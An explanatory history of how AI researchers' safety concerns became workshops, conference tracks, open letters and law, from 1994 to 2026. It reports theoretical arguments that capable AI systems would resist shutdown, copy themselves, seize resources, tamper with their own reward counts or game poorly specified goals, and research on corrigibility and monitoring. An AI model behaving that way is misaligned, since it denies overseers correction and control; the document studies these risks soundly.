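# How AI researchers' safety concerns moved from workshops to conferences, open letters and law

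## What counts as institutionalising a safety concern?

AI safety is work to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, limit or stop a system. The worry is nearly as old as the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). AI researchers began to take up such questions together in 2009. Over the next seventeen years their concerns passed through workshops, conference programmes, open letters and government expert bodies, and some of them became binding law in the EU AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the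 power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products.

A safety concern is institutionalised when it has a lasting place that does not depend on the people who first raised it, such as a recurring event, a rule, a paid post or a legal duty. Publicity is a poor guide to whether this has happened, because an open letter with thousands of signatures can lead to no lasting change, while a little-noticed question on a submission form can stay in use after everyone who argued for it has left.

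### The community and its conferences

The AI research community consists of the people who do or study AI research in universities, companies and non-profits, along with their professional societies and conferences. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) also counts campaigners and some technology workers as members, though it concentrates on company and university laboratories in the United States and Europe.

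The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a professional society for AI, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is one for computing as a whole. AAAI's large annual conference, also called AAAI, and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) both cover AI broadly. Three other conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, developed around machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so what gets accepted affects who gets hired and which problems a doctoral student can reasonably work on. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

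The easiest way to bring a safety concern into a major AI conference is through a workshop, a one- or two-day meeting attached to the conference. Organisers must reapply each year. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals for December 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026). ICLR accepted 40 of 135 the same year, a number set by the rooms available at its Rio de Janeiro venue. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues tell applicants that belonging to an existing series neither helps nor hurts a proposal, and ask any series to include organisers who have not run it before. Workshop papers do not appear in the conference proceedings. NeurIPS pays no travel costs for organisers or speakers, and some workshops have raised outside money to bring speakers in. A safety workshop that has run for five consecutive years has therefore been selected five times, which is decent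 evidence of continuing interest but does not guarantee it a place in the sixth year.

A track is a category of papers within the main conference, with its own reviewers or criteria. AAAI (2026) lists two chairs and five review criteria for its Special Track on AI Alignment, planned for the February 2027 conference. One criterion is relevance to alignment, the problem of making the goals and actions of AI systems fit human values. Authors must choose between this track and the main one, because AAAI will not transfer papers. AAAI includes the track's papers in its proceedings, so authors get a full publication, which a workshop would not give them. The conference has to find chairs and reviewers who know the subject.

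A conference track can continue while its subject changes. AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* introduced a new track for the 2023 conference. A year later AAAI added "Responsible" to the name, and by 2025 the special track was on AI Alignment.

A separate conference takes the most money and effort to set up. Its founders need a programme committee, reviewers, a venue, a sponsor and authors willing to send good work to an unproven outlet. Once it is running, no workshop chair elsewhere can drop the subject to make room for another. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, where Belfield presented his paper, is one example. The drawback is that researchers who have no interest in the subject can stay away.

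A submission rule reaches those researchers. In 2020 NeurIPS required every submitting author to discuss the broader impact of the work, good and bad, and let technical reviewers refer troubling papers to a team of ethics experts. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, treated this as an experiment in community self-governance, and compared it with the boards that approve research on human subjects and with the impact statements that funders demand. Organisers can easily revise such a rule. The chairs soon replaced the separate section with a checklist, as *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) records. NeurIPS (2026), in its *Main Track Handbook*, still makes the checklist compulsory and expects authors to consider possible harm, but no longer requires a section on broader impacts. The rule has therefore survived in a weaker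 form, which takes very little work for the organisers and a little for each of many thousands of authors.

### Three meanings of "safety"

This history is harder to follow because the people involved have meant at least three things by "safety": engineering reliability, control over very capable systems, and protection of people from harms that AI causes now.

AAAI's 2023 track was about reliability. AAAI invited papers on measuring uncertainty, handling unfamiliar data and verifying systems by formal methods, and one of the three co-chairs came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. None of the nine listed topics concerned a system that resists its operators, so the track is not proof that AAAI had adopted the fear of runaway machines.

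Loss of control is a different problem, as shown by an argument about off-switches that Burden et al. take from work by Soares and colleagues. Suppose designers build a system to maximise some measure of value and must decide how much value it assigns to being switched off. If they set the figure too low, the system has a reason to resist. If they set it too high, the system has a reason to behave badly enough that people switch it off. If they set it so that the system is indifferent to being switched off, the system has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they fail. The argument assumes that the system maximises expected value, and Burden et al. leave open whether generally intelligent systems would do so. But none of this behaviour requires a malfunction, so a system could pass every reliability test and people could still be unable to correct it.

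An AI system can cause present harm without malfunctioning or escaping human control. A hiring model that rejects qualified women harms them even if its owner fully controls it. This is the sense closest to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which covers eight areas of concern, including discrimination, surveillance, deception and the environment. Under "safety", the code covers technology that could injure or kill people through its use, side effects or misuse. An author could address all eight areas without considering whether people would still be able to stop a future system.

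In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think the divisions do damage. They define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They argue that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems or treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. How a field is defined affects which researchers work together and whom politicians invite as experts.

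As a proposal about how people should use the term, this has considerable merit. But the narrower usage is better for describing what happened between 2009 and 2026. Work on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI, or AI ethics, had its own conferences and largely its own authors, and a single label would hide the cases in which one group gained a place and the other did not.

### When experts persuade governments

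A conference can change its own rules, but to change a law, researchers have to persuade people outside the field. Political scientists call groups that do this epistemic communities, meaning networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and pursue a common policy aim. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, distinguishes them from advocacy networks, which rely on shared values, and from companies, which act from self-interest. A standard example is the American arms-control experts whose ideas influenced the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles.

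Cross gathered earlier findings on when these communities succeed, and Belfield turned them into five conditions, each of which he thought AI researchers met, at least in part, by 2020:

- The issue is uncertain and politically salient, so that officials want help. AI was complicated and new, and governments had begun to care about it.
- The experts can reach decision-makers and understand them. Belfield pointed to the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, where AI researchers had anticipated the positions of national delegations.
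- The field has "policy field coherence", which means respected numbers, a technical subject and aims that fit the norms of existing institutions. Researchers had good data on bias and error rates. They had none on the humanitarian effects of autonomous weapons, which nobody had yet deployed.
- The experts arrive early, or work on the technocratic parts of a decision. In 2015 they had helped to set the terms of the debate on safe and beneficial AI before governments wrote their national strategies.
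- The experts are credible, and more united than their competitors. Belfield found them fairly united in wanting governments and companies to take the effects of AI seriously, and much less so on whether to work with armed forces.

These conditions are less firm than a list makes them look. Cross was summarising other people's case studies, and her own hypothesis gives most weight to cohesion and professionalism inside the group. Belfield also misstates one of the conditions. In Cross's summary, experts do better when an issue involves natural systems, such as the environment, than when it involves social ones, but Belfield writes "technical systems" instead of natural ones. AI fits Belfield's wording far better than Cross's, because much of the worry about AI is about how companies, states and the public use it, which is a social issue.

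Belfield based his forecast on these conditions. As AI became familiar, the terms of the debate would become more fixed and the issue more partisan, so researchers might have less influence. He thought they were unlikely to lose it entirely, because new capabilities would keep producing policy problems that officials did not understand. He named language models as a possible source of such problems, which was a good example. But his forecast is hard to disprove, since it fits almost any outcome short of researchers' complete exclusion.

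Belfield also thought the job market gave AI researchers power. Most are employees, and in 2020 employers were competing for too few of them, so a threat to leave was hard to ignore. The estimates he found of their number ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. He expected the supply to grow, and wondered whether newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences would be as united. That question has become more pressing because submissions to NeurIPS have more than doubled since then, although a rise in papers does not by itself measure disagreement.

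Cross reports several objections to this approach. Some critics doubt that experts have the easy access to power that the theory assumes. Others suspect that experts win by bargaining in coalitions like everyone else, or that they pursue their own professional interests, which is clearly plausible where leading experts work for the companies that a law would regulate. A later survey chapter, *Epistemic Communities*, adds that relatively few studies have explicitly tested the concept or developed its theory. The five conditions are therefore best used as a list of things to look for.

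### Three tests of influence

It is easy to show that researchers wanted something and that a government later did it, but harder to show that the government did it because of them. Three kinds of evidence help: the timing, whether the same people were involved throughout, and changes in the text.

Timing is the strongest evidence that a letter influenced a decision when the letter's demand is specific and the decision follows soon after. In April 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, and in June, Belfield notes, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Few other explanations are plausible over two months, though commercial or public pressure could have contributed. When a general appeal in 2015 is followed by a law in 2024, many other explanations are possible, including a common cause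 such as a startling new product that alarmed both researchers and legislators. Timing is more decisive in ruling out a letter's influence, since a decision made before the letter cannot have resulted from it, although the signatories may have been making the same case in private for years.

Continuity of people means that some of the people at an early meeting later served on a body that gave advice or drafted a rule. It shows that ideas could have travelled from one to the other, but not whose ideas prevailed. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members from universities, civil society and industry, and membership alone does not show how much a researcher influenced the group's conclusions. Members may also have changed their views or employers since the early meeting.

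Changes in text usually give the firmest evidence. If researchers propose a clause that is missing from one draft and present in the next, few explanations are plausible, though another group may have asked for the same words. Between the 2023 and 2027 conferences, the topics in AAAI's calls for papers moved from uncertainty and verification to the oversight of systems that conduct AI research. This shows that the organisers' idea of safety widened, but not who persuaded them. Changes in text also do not show whether anyone behaved differently afterwards, and a private conversation may shape a decision without leaving any wording to compare.

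All three kinds of evidence together make a strong case, and testimony from the people who made the decision makes it stronger. Cross recommends interviews and process-tracing, which means reconstructing a decision step by step. Even all this evidence can't fully establish whether the same thing would have happened anyway.

### Chronology, 2009–2026

The steps below overlap. Researchers kept holding workshops after safety had its own conference track, and they published open letters while legislators were already drafting laws. The order of the rows is not evidence that one event caused the next.

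| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | An AAAI panel discusses the long-term effects of AI research |
| January 2015 | A conference in Puerto Rico leads to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI |
| January 2017 | The Asilomar conference produces a set of AI principles |
| February 2018 | Two separate conferences on AI ethics hold their first meetings |
| April 2019 | The European Commission's expert group publishes its ethics guidelines |
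| 2020 | NeurIPS requires authors to discuss the broader impact of their work |
| February 2023 | AAAI holds its first special track on safe and robust AI |
| March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| January 2025 | An international team of experts publishes the first International AI Safety Report |
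| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce the Act's rules for those models |

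## When did AI researchers first meet to discuss the risks of their own work?

AAAI held a symposium on the safety of learning software in 2002. At a later workshop in Memphis, a speaker argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist any attempt to switch it off. In February 2009, members of a panel set up by AAAI met in California to consider, among other things, whether people might lose control of AI. These gatherings were small, and AI researchers had already asked in print by 1994 how to stop an obedient machine from doing harm.

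### Precedents, 1994–2008

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how designers could make a software agent, a program that acts on its own to reach a goal, obey the first rule Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, which forbids them to injure people or let them come to harm. Their examples were more mundane than Asimov's and involved machines that cause damage or danger while carrying out their orders. An agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup. A construction robot fills a pothole and leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. Weld and Etzioni called their paper a "call to arms" and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe.

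They added two kinds of constraint to classical planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal. Let C be a condition, such as "every file has a copy on tape". Under the constraint dont-disturb(C), no action in the plan may make C false for any file that satisfied it at the start. Under the weaker constraint restore(C), the agent may make C false along the way but must make it true again by the end, unless the goal requires otherwise. A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's order, which takes priority over a restore constraint.

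Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint. If it finds a conflict, it can check whether the effect already held at the start, prevent a conditional effect from occurring, add a step that prevents the harm, or refuse the action. An agent trying to free disk space must therefore archive a paper that has no backup before deleting it, or leave the file alone.

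Weld and Etzioni did not claim that this was the right way to formalise Asimov's law. They assumed that the agent has complete and correct information, that its actions have predictable effects, and that nothing else changes its world. Even a fully informed agent would protect only the things that somebody had thought to list. They considered giving the agent a utility function instead, which ranks all outcomes numerically, but an agent that looks for the best plan may have to examine every possible plan.

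Pynadath and Tambe (2001) answered the call with a workshop paper, *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms*. Gordon (2011) also answered it in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, which first appeared in 2000 and deals with agents that learn. A safety check before release is no longer enough once such an agent changes its own plan. Gordon's agents follow plans with a finite number of states. Each time an agent learns something, a program called a model checker searches every state the plan can reach for a violation of a stated property, such as "never delete a user's file". Because the search time grows exponentially with the number of agents, Gordon proved that some kinds of learned change can never break certain properties, and wrote faster checks for the others. In her tests, one of these checks ran up to half a billion times faster than standard verification.

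In March 2002, safe learning was one of nine topics at AAAI's spring symposia in Palo Alto. The ten papers in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* ranged from control theory and software for cars to learning in monkeys, and most of the titles suggest a concern with reliability. *User-agent value alignment* stands out now because of its vocabulary. In it, Shapiro and Schachter (2002) borrowed the principal–agent problem from economics, in which one party must delegate work to another whose values differ from its own. They made the user the principal and a machine the agent, and offered a proof that the conditions for trust between them can always be created, even when the two do not share a way of describing the problem. The machine they had in mind could perceive and do only a limited number of things, so the proof offers little reassurance about more capable ones. Still, the alignment of machine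 values with human ones was a subject at an AAAI meeting seven years before the society's panel met.

Loss of control came up more directly at the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-08), held in Memphis in March 2008 in cooperation with AAAI. Its participants wanted to build general intelligence rather than programs for single tasks. The *Workshop on the Sociocultural, Ethical and Futurological Implications of Artificial General Intelligence* followed the main conference, with talks such as "The Artilect War" and "Engineering Utopia". Steve Omohundro had a ten-minute slot to speak there. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) had already set out his argument at greater length, and the conference published the paper in its proceedings.

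In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) applied the argument to any sufficiently powerful system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however its designers built it. Such a system gains from improving its own software, because the benefit lasts for the rest of its existence. But a careless change could alter its goal, which would be a disaster by the standard of its current goal, so it has reason to make the goal explicit and protect it. It also has reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences, because an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources. According to the expected utility theorem of economics, an agent can avoid all such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. A chess robot can't play chess once someone turns it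 off, and it could play better with more energy and matter. Omohundro concluded that, without very careful design, the robot would resist its owners, copy itself to other machines and take resources without regard for who got hurt.

He allowed for exceptions: a system might, for example, rewrite its own goals to include costly revenge if the threat would deter an enemy. He also distinguished the robot that aims to win games from one that aims to increase its internal count of wins. The second robot could raise the count and stop playing.

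Omohundro's argument reasons from first principles, with no experiment behind it. The theorem describes an agent that nobody can exploit, but it doesn't show that a program people build will look for its own inconsistencies. A chess program of 2008, for example, would not have represented the fact that it could be unplugged. Omohundro could fairly reply that he was talking about far more powerful systems, but that also made his argument easy to set aside for anyone whose own programs were nothing like that.

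Most of the sustained work on the problem took place outside the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a safe and very advanced AI. He tried to specify a broadly benevolent "Friendly AI" and proposed that it should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The institute later turned from building such a system to studying its dangers. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied threats to human survival. Bostrom also asked what a machine much cleverer than people might do with a trivial goal such as making paperclips. Burden et al. credit both men with moving the subject from speculation towards decision theory. But much of the discussion took place in online communities and the new research centres, and researchers whose careers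 depended on the main AI conferences had little professional reason to follow it. The systems being discussed did not exist, and the public had learned of runaway machine intelligence largely through science fiction and predictions of a "singularity", a point at which technological progress becomes too fast to comprehend. Bart Selman of Cornell University, who co-chaired the AAAI panel, later recalled that researchers had found the warnings from outside too alarmist.

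### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Selman. AAAI asked the panel to review concerns about loss of human control, to consider social, legal and ethical problems, and to decide whether researchers needed guidelines or policies to constrain autonomous systems. The agenda explicitly mentioned I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and Asimov's laws.

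The panel had 25 members, including the chairs. Among the members were Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State, Barbara Grosz, Margaret Boden, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Etzioni was also a member, as was Milind Tambe, who had answered Etzioni's call to arms. The panel did not include Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro, who had done the most to develop the concern it was assessing.

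Members worked in three subgroups by email and telephone for several months, then met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. AAAI gives the dates as 21–22 February 2009 and lists 19 of the 25 members, not including Etzioni, as attending.

In August the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published their findings in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They expressed great optimism about what AI would do for medicine, transport, education and science, and then discussed each subgroup in turn.

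David McAllester chaired the subgroup on pace, concerns and control. Its members thought that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the ordinary problems of putting AI to use. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

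According to the same report, panellists agreed on the value of more research into how to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and technical work on how likely its different versions were and what risks each would bring.

These recommendations do not fit together well. If researchers had yet to define the phenomenon or work out its likelihood, it was too early to reassure the public about it. Horvitz and Selman also reported the scepticism with little of the reasoning behind it, and they recorded no vote, probability or named dissent. The report is good evidence of what a group of leading researchers thought in 2009, but it does little to show that they were right.

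Tambe's subgroup, which AAAI had first titled "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", dealt with shorter-term challenges. Its members proposed more research on using AI to protect privacy, on machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and on smooth transfers of control between a machine and a person. They also feared that criminals or hostile governments would build malicious software that would learn about individuals over a long period and then act in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but recommended work on defences before one appeared. The panel recommended less preparation for loss of control.

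The subgroup on ethical and legal issues, led by David Waltz, asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a harmful and unforeseen decision, such as one about medical treatment or weapon targeting. It also considered machines that display feelings they do not have, such as care for the user. Its members wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to take part in further research.

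### The comparison with 1975

Horvitz and Selman said they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but they also wanted to share in the reputation of an earlier meeting there. In 1975 molecular biologists had met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, a set of new techniques for modifying genetic material, with a recent moratorium on such research still on people's minds. Their meeting became a model of scientists taking responsibility for the dangers of their own work. Horvitz and Selman hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable for the public as the biologists' had been.

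Beyond that, they rejected the parallel. The biologists had faced sudden developments that needed an urgent response. AI had no moratorium, and the chairs described its progress as relatively graceful; researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, at a time when *The Singularity Is Near* was a book and would soon be a film. The chairs did see some reasons for attention inside the field, since companies were deploying more AI and toolkits were spreading its methods to developers who were not researchers.

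Selman later gave a different reason for the contrast in *Intelligence Explosion*. The biologists' experiments posed an immediate risk to laboratory staff and the public, and physical containment, together with a ban on some experiments, largely dealt with it. AI has no obvious equivalent. Selman thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying techniques, because face recognition already existed and driverless cars also need autonomy. This explanation has held up better than the earlier one about slow progress, because the lack of a containable experiment is a problem however fast the field moves.

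### What came of the panel

Horvitz and Selman presented the work to the wider field before they published anything. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) was a one-hour session in Pasadena on 15 July, where six panel members gave highlights of the discussions. The six included Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester, whose subgroup had dealt with control.

The press took more interest in the part of the study that the panel was most doubtful about. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a *New York Times* article of 25 July headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", and a piece two days later in which *New Scientist* asked "What's the worst that could happen?" Both came out before the interim report. The panel had wanted to reassure the public, but its study led to headlines about worried scientists, although headlines don't show how carefully the journalists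 treated the subject.

The panel almost certainly never followed its interim report with a final one. In August 2009 Horvitz and Selman wrote that it had not yet done so. AAAI's page about the study, which the society still maintains in 2026, has the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena but nothing later. When the panel's successors described its output in 2016, they mentioned only "a short written report".

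The panel led to a lasting project. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, explained that many of the questions from 2009 were too large for a single study and he had looked for a host stable enough to keep studying them for a century. He approached colleagues at Stanford University early in 2014, and the university accepted his proposal in June. A standing committee with rotating membership appoints a new study panel every five years, and the panel spends about a year on a public assessment of AI and its effects. The project has an endowment, so it does not depend on Horvitz or on the interest of a particular AAAI president.

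The evidence that the 2009 panel influenced this study is unusually strong. Horvitz, who founded both, says the study grew out of the panel. He also credits the AAAI discussions for three of the topics he proposed: legal liability, criminal uses of AI, and methods for keeping autonomous systems' behaviour safe. Four of the seven members of the standing committee in 2016 had served on the AAAI panel, as had five of the seventeen members of the first study panel, including its chair, Peter Stone.

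It is less clear how much the new study did to advance the concern about control. Horvitz listed loss of control as one of eighteen topics. The 2009 panel had judged such outcomes unlikely, but he now asked whether they were possible, how they might arise and what research would reduce the danger. He also thought research might calm people by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible, and he expected delays in deploying useful AI to remain a bigger problem than the harms some people feared.

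The first assessment from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), gave little space to loss of control. It concentrated on a typical North American city and on eight areas of life, such as transport, health care and employment, and left out military uses. Its panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and judged that machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. The panel also warned that fear could drive AI development underground and so obstruct work on safety. It recommended more technical expertise in government and more research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects. Horvitz had set up regular expert reviews of AI in general, which left the experts free to decide that loss of control needed little attention.

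### Why opinion shifted

About five years after the panel, Selman recalled that its members had wanted careful study but saw no great urgency. He said that a good fraction of AI researchers now felt differently because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

His main reason was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years of effort. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning by assuming that something else would describe the system's surroundings, but nothing could do so reliably. Selman said that even Stanley, the driverless car associated with Thrun, had driven around "blind" in 2005. Once machines could recognise what was in front of them, decades of techniques became usable in the physical world, and Selman expected the combination to change the field.

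Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of simple units on large amounts of data, was behind the improvement. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman also pointed to data supplied by crowds of people online, large engineering teams such as the one behind IBM's Watson, and commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale the field had never seen. He thought some problems remained. Programs still struggled with sentences such as "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam", where a reader has to work out that "it" refers to the table, not the ball.

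Selman mentioned in passing that nobody had predicted the success of deep learning, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks before it came. Part of the 2009 panel's case for calm had been that AI was advancing slowly, but the people best placed to judge its pace then missed the most important advance of the next few years. Their confidence about timing therefore deserved less weight than their standing in the field suggested, though their surprise does not show that an intelligence explosion was any more likely than they had thought.

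Selman's account is one participant's recollection, and he offered no survey to show how large the "good fraction" was. The 2016 study panel, which included several of the same people, was still doubtful about two years later. Selman also attributed the change entirely to events inside the field and gave no credit to the outsiders' arguments. Burden et al. attach more importance to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which gathered those arguments, received a fair amount of press coverage and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. They suggest that the publicity may have helped bring in research and money. The two explanations are compatible, since technical progress could have made researchers more willing to hear a case that Bostrom had just made easier to find. But the main arguments had been available since at least 2008, when Omohundro gave his talk, and they had persuaded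 few people in the field until the machines improved.

Even among researchers who now expected human-level AI, Selman saw no consensus about what to do. He thought the most promising approach was to build in safeguards to keep a system's behaviour within acceptable limits, using either constraints that designers could prove it would obey or separate AI modules that would monitor it as it ran. The provable constraints were similar to what Weld, Etzioni and Gordon had attempted, and to the verification research that the panel had recommended in 2009. Ordinary computer scientists could also work on them without deciding whether the singularity was near, which made them a practical subject for the researchers who met in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

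## How did safety become a research agenda between 2015 and 2017?

The Puerto Rico meeting was the first conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. None of its five founders was an established AI researcher. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre were physicists, Jaan Tallinn had been a founding engineer of Skype, Meia Chita-Tegmark worked in developmental psychology, and Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics. Within about two years, the institute helped produce a list of research problems, a grant programme to fund work on them, and a set of principles that many of the field's leaders signed.

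### The Puerto Rico conference

The founders of the Future of Life Institute recruited leaders of the field to plan the conference programme. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 11 members of the scientific organising committee, and Tegmark is the only one who founded the institute. The others included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook; Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI; and all three founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier.

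The institute, Tallinn and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he had also co-founded, provided money and organisational support. CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, named only Tallinn as the funder. He was already funding several organisations that studied threats to human survival.

The Future of Life Institute's attendee list, *The Future of AI* (2015), contains 77 biographies. The caption to the group photograph names 79 people, seven of whom are not on the list, which brings the total to 84. Horvitz and Norvig are not among them. At least 11 of the 77 people on the list worked for Google or DeepMind, including Google's general counsel.

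Unlike the AAAI panel, the conference included outsiders who had warned about loss of control. At least four former panellists (Selman, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden) met Bostrom and Yudkowsky in person. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky sat on the panel that followed.

That was one of five three-hour sessions. The others were an overview, a discussion of jobs and the economy, a debate about how and when anyone might build human-level AI, and a morning on law and ethics that covered liability, criminal uses and military systems. In the early afternoons the participants split into groups on the beach. The organisers did not include discrimination by AI systems in their list of questions.

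The organisers of the Puerto Rico meeting admitted no journalists, so that people would speak candidly. Researchers had some reason to want privacy after the headlines about the AAAI panel. The organisers also said they were applying the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. Their version was stricter and barred people from sharing anyone else's talk or statements without permission. The institute later posted slides from 13 of the 17 scheduled talks, but there is no public record of the panel discussions, so it is impossible to tell whether anyone there changed anyone else's mind.

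### The letter and its research priorities

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote the first drafts of an open letter and a longer document on research priorities, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dewey worked. The Future of Life Institute circulated the letter to people at the conference, and Galef (2015) announced it publicly on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*.

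*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's open letter, cited recent successes in tasks such as speech recognition and driving. Its signatories expected more investment now that small improvements were worth large sums of money, and they thought AI might help to end disease and poverty. They argued that, because progress was steady, researchers should work on making AI beneficial as well as more capable, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

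The 2015 open letter "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" did not ask anyone to stop or slow AI development and made no demands of governments. It described the dangers only as "pitfalls", which it did not define. A person could sign it without believing that machines would ever match human intelligence or that losing control of them was a realistic prospect.

The letter's mildness was useful because Tegmark wanted to find common ground between people who saw superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's survival and people such as Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage of the risks was giving the field a bad name. Etzioni signed, as did Daniel Weld, his co-author from 1994. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro also signed, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading figures in deep learning. The letter could lend respectability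 to a problem Yudkowsky had worked on for years, and could help Etzioni show that AI researchers were behaving responsibly. Because people could sign for such different reasons, a signature is very weak evidence of what the signatory believed about loss of control.

The longer document has more content. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the computer science into four problems:

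- Verification is proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?").
- Validity is making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not behave in unwanted ways ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security is preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control is keeping meaningful human authority over a system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

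A system can be verified without being valid. Verification proves that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even when the proof is correct, the system can do harm because φ is false in the real world or because ψ leaves out something people care about. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. A proof can't catch this mistake because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

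Russell and colleagues discussed all four problems twice, first for existing and near-term systems and then for much more capable ones. In a driverless car, control means deciding when and how to hand the wheel back to a person. Controlling a very capable system raises Omohundro's off-switch problem, and they proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or correction. Validity also becomes harder, because nobody could write down all human values in advance. One possible answer was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by watching what they do.

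Some of the long-term work was highly theoretical. Ideally, a system that rewrites itself would prove that each new version is safe before switching to it. But because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, establish the reliability of another system like itself without becoming inconsistent. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could get around this.

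Russell and colleagues gave economics and law separate sections. They suggested that economists could forecast which jobs would disappear first and study whether people flourish without work. Lawyers could ask who pays when a driverless car crashes. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". Other legal and ethical topics were privacy, autonomous weapons and the professional duties of computer scientists. Russell and colleagues did not list bias in automated decisions as a topic, although they warned that the losses from automation might fall unequally by race, class and gender.

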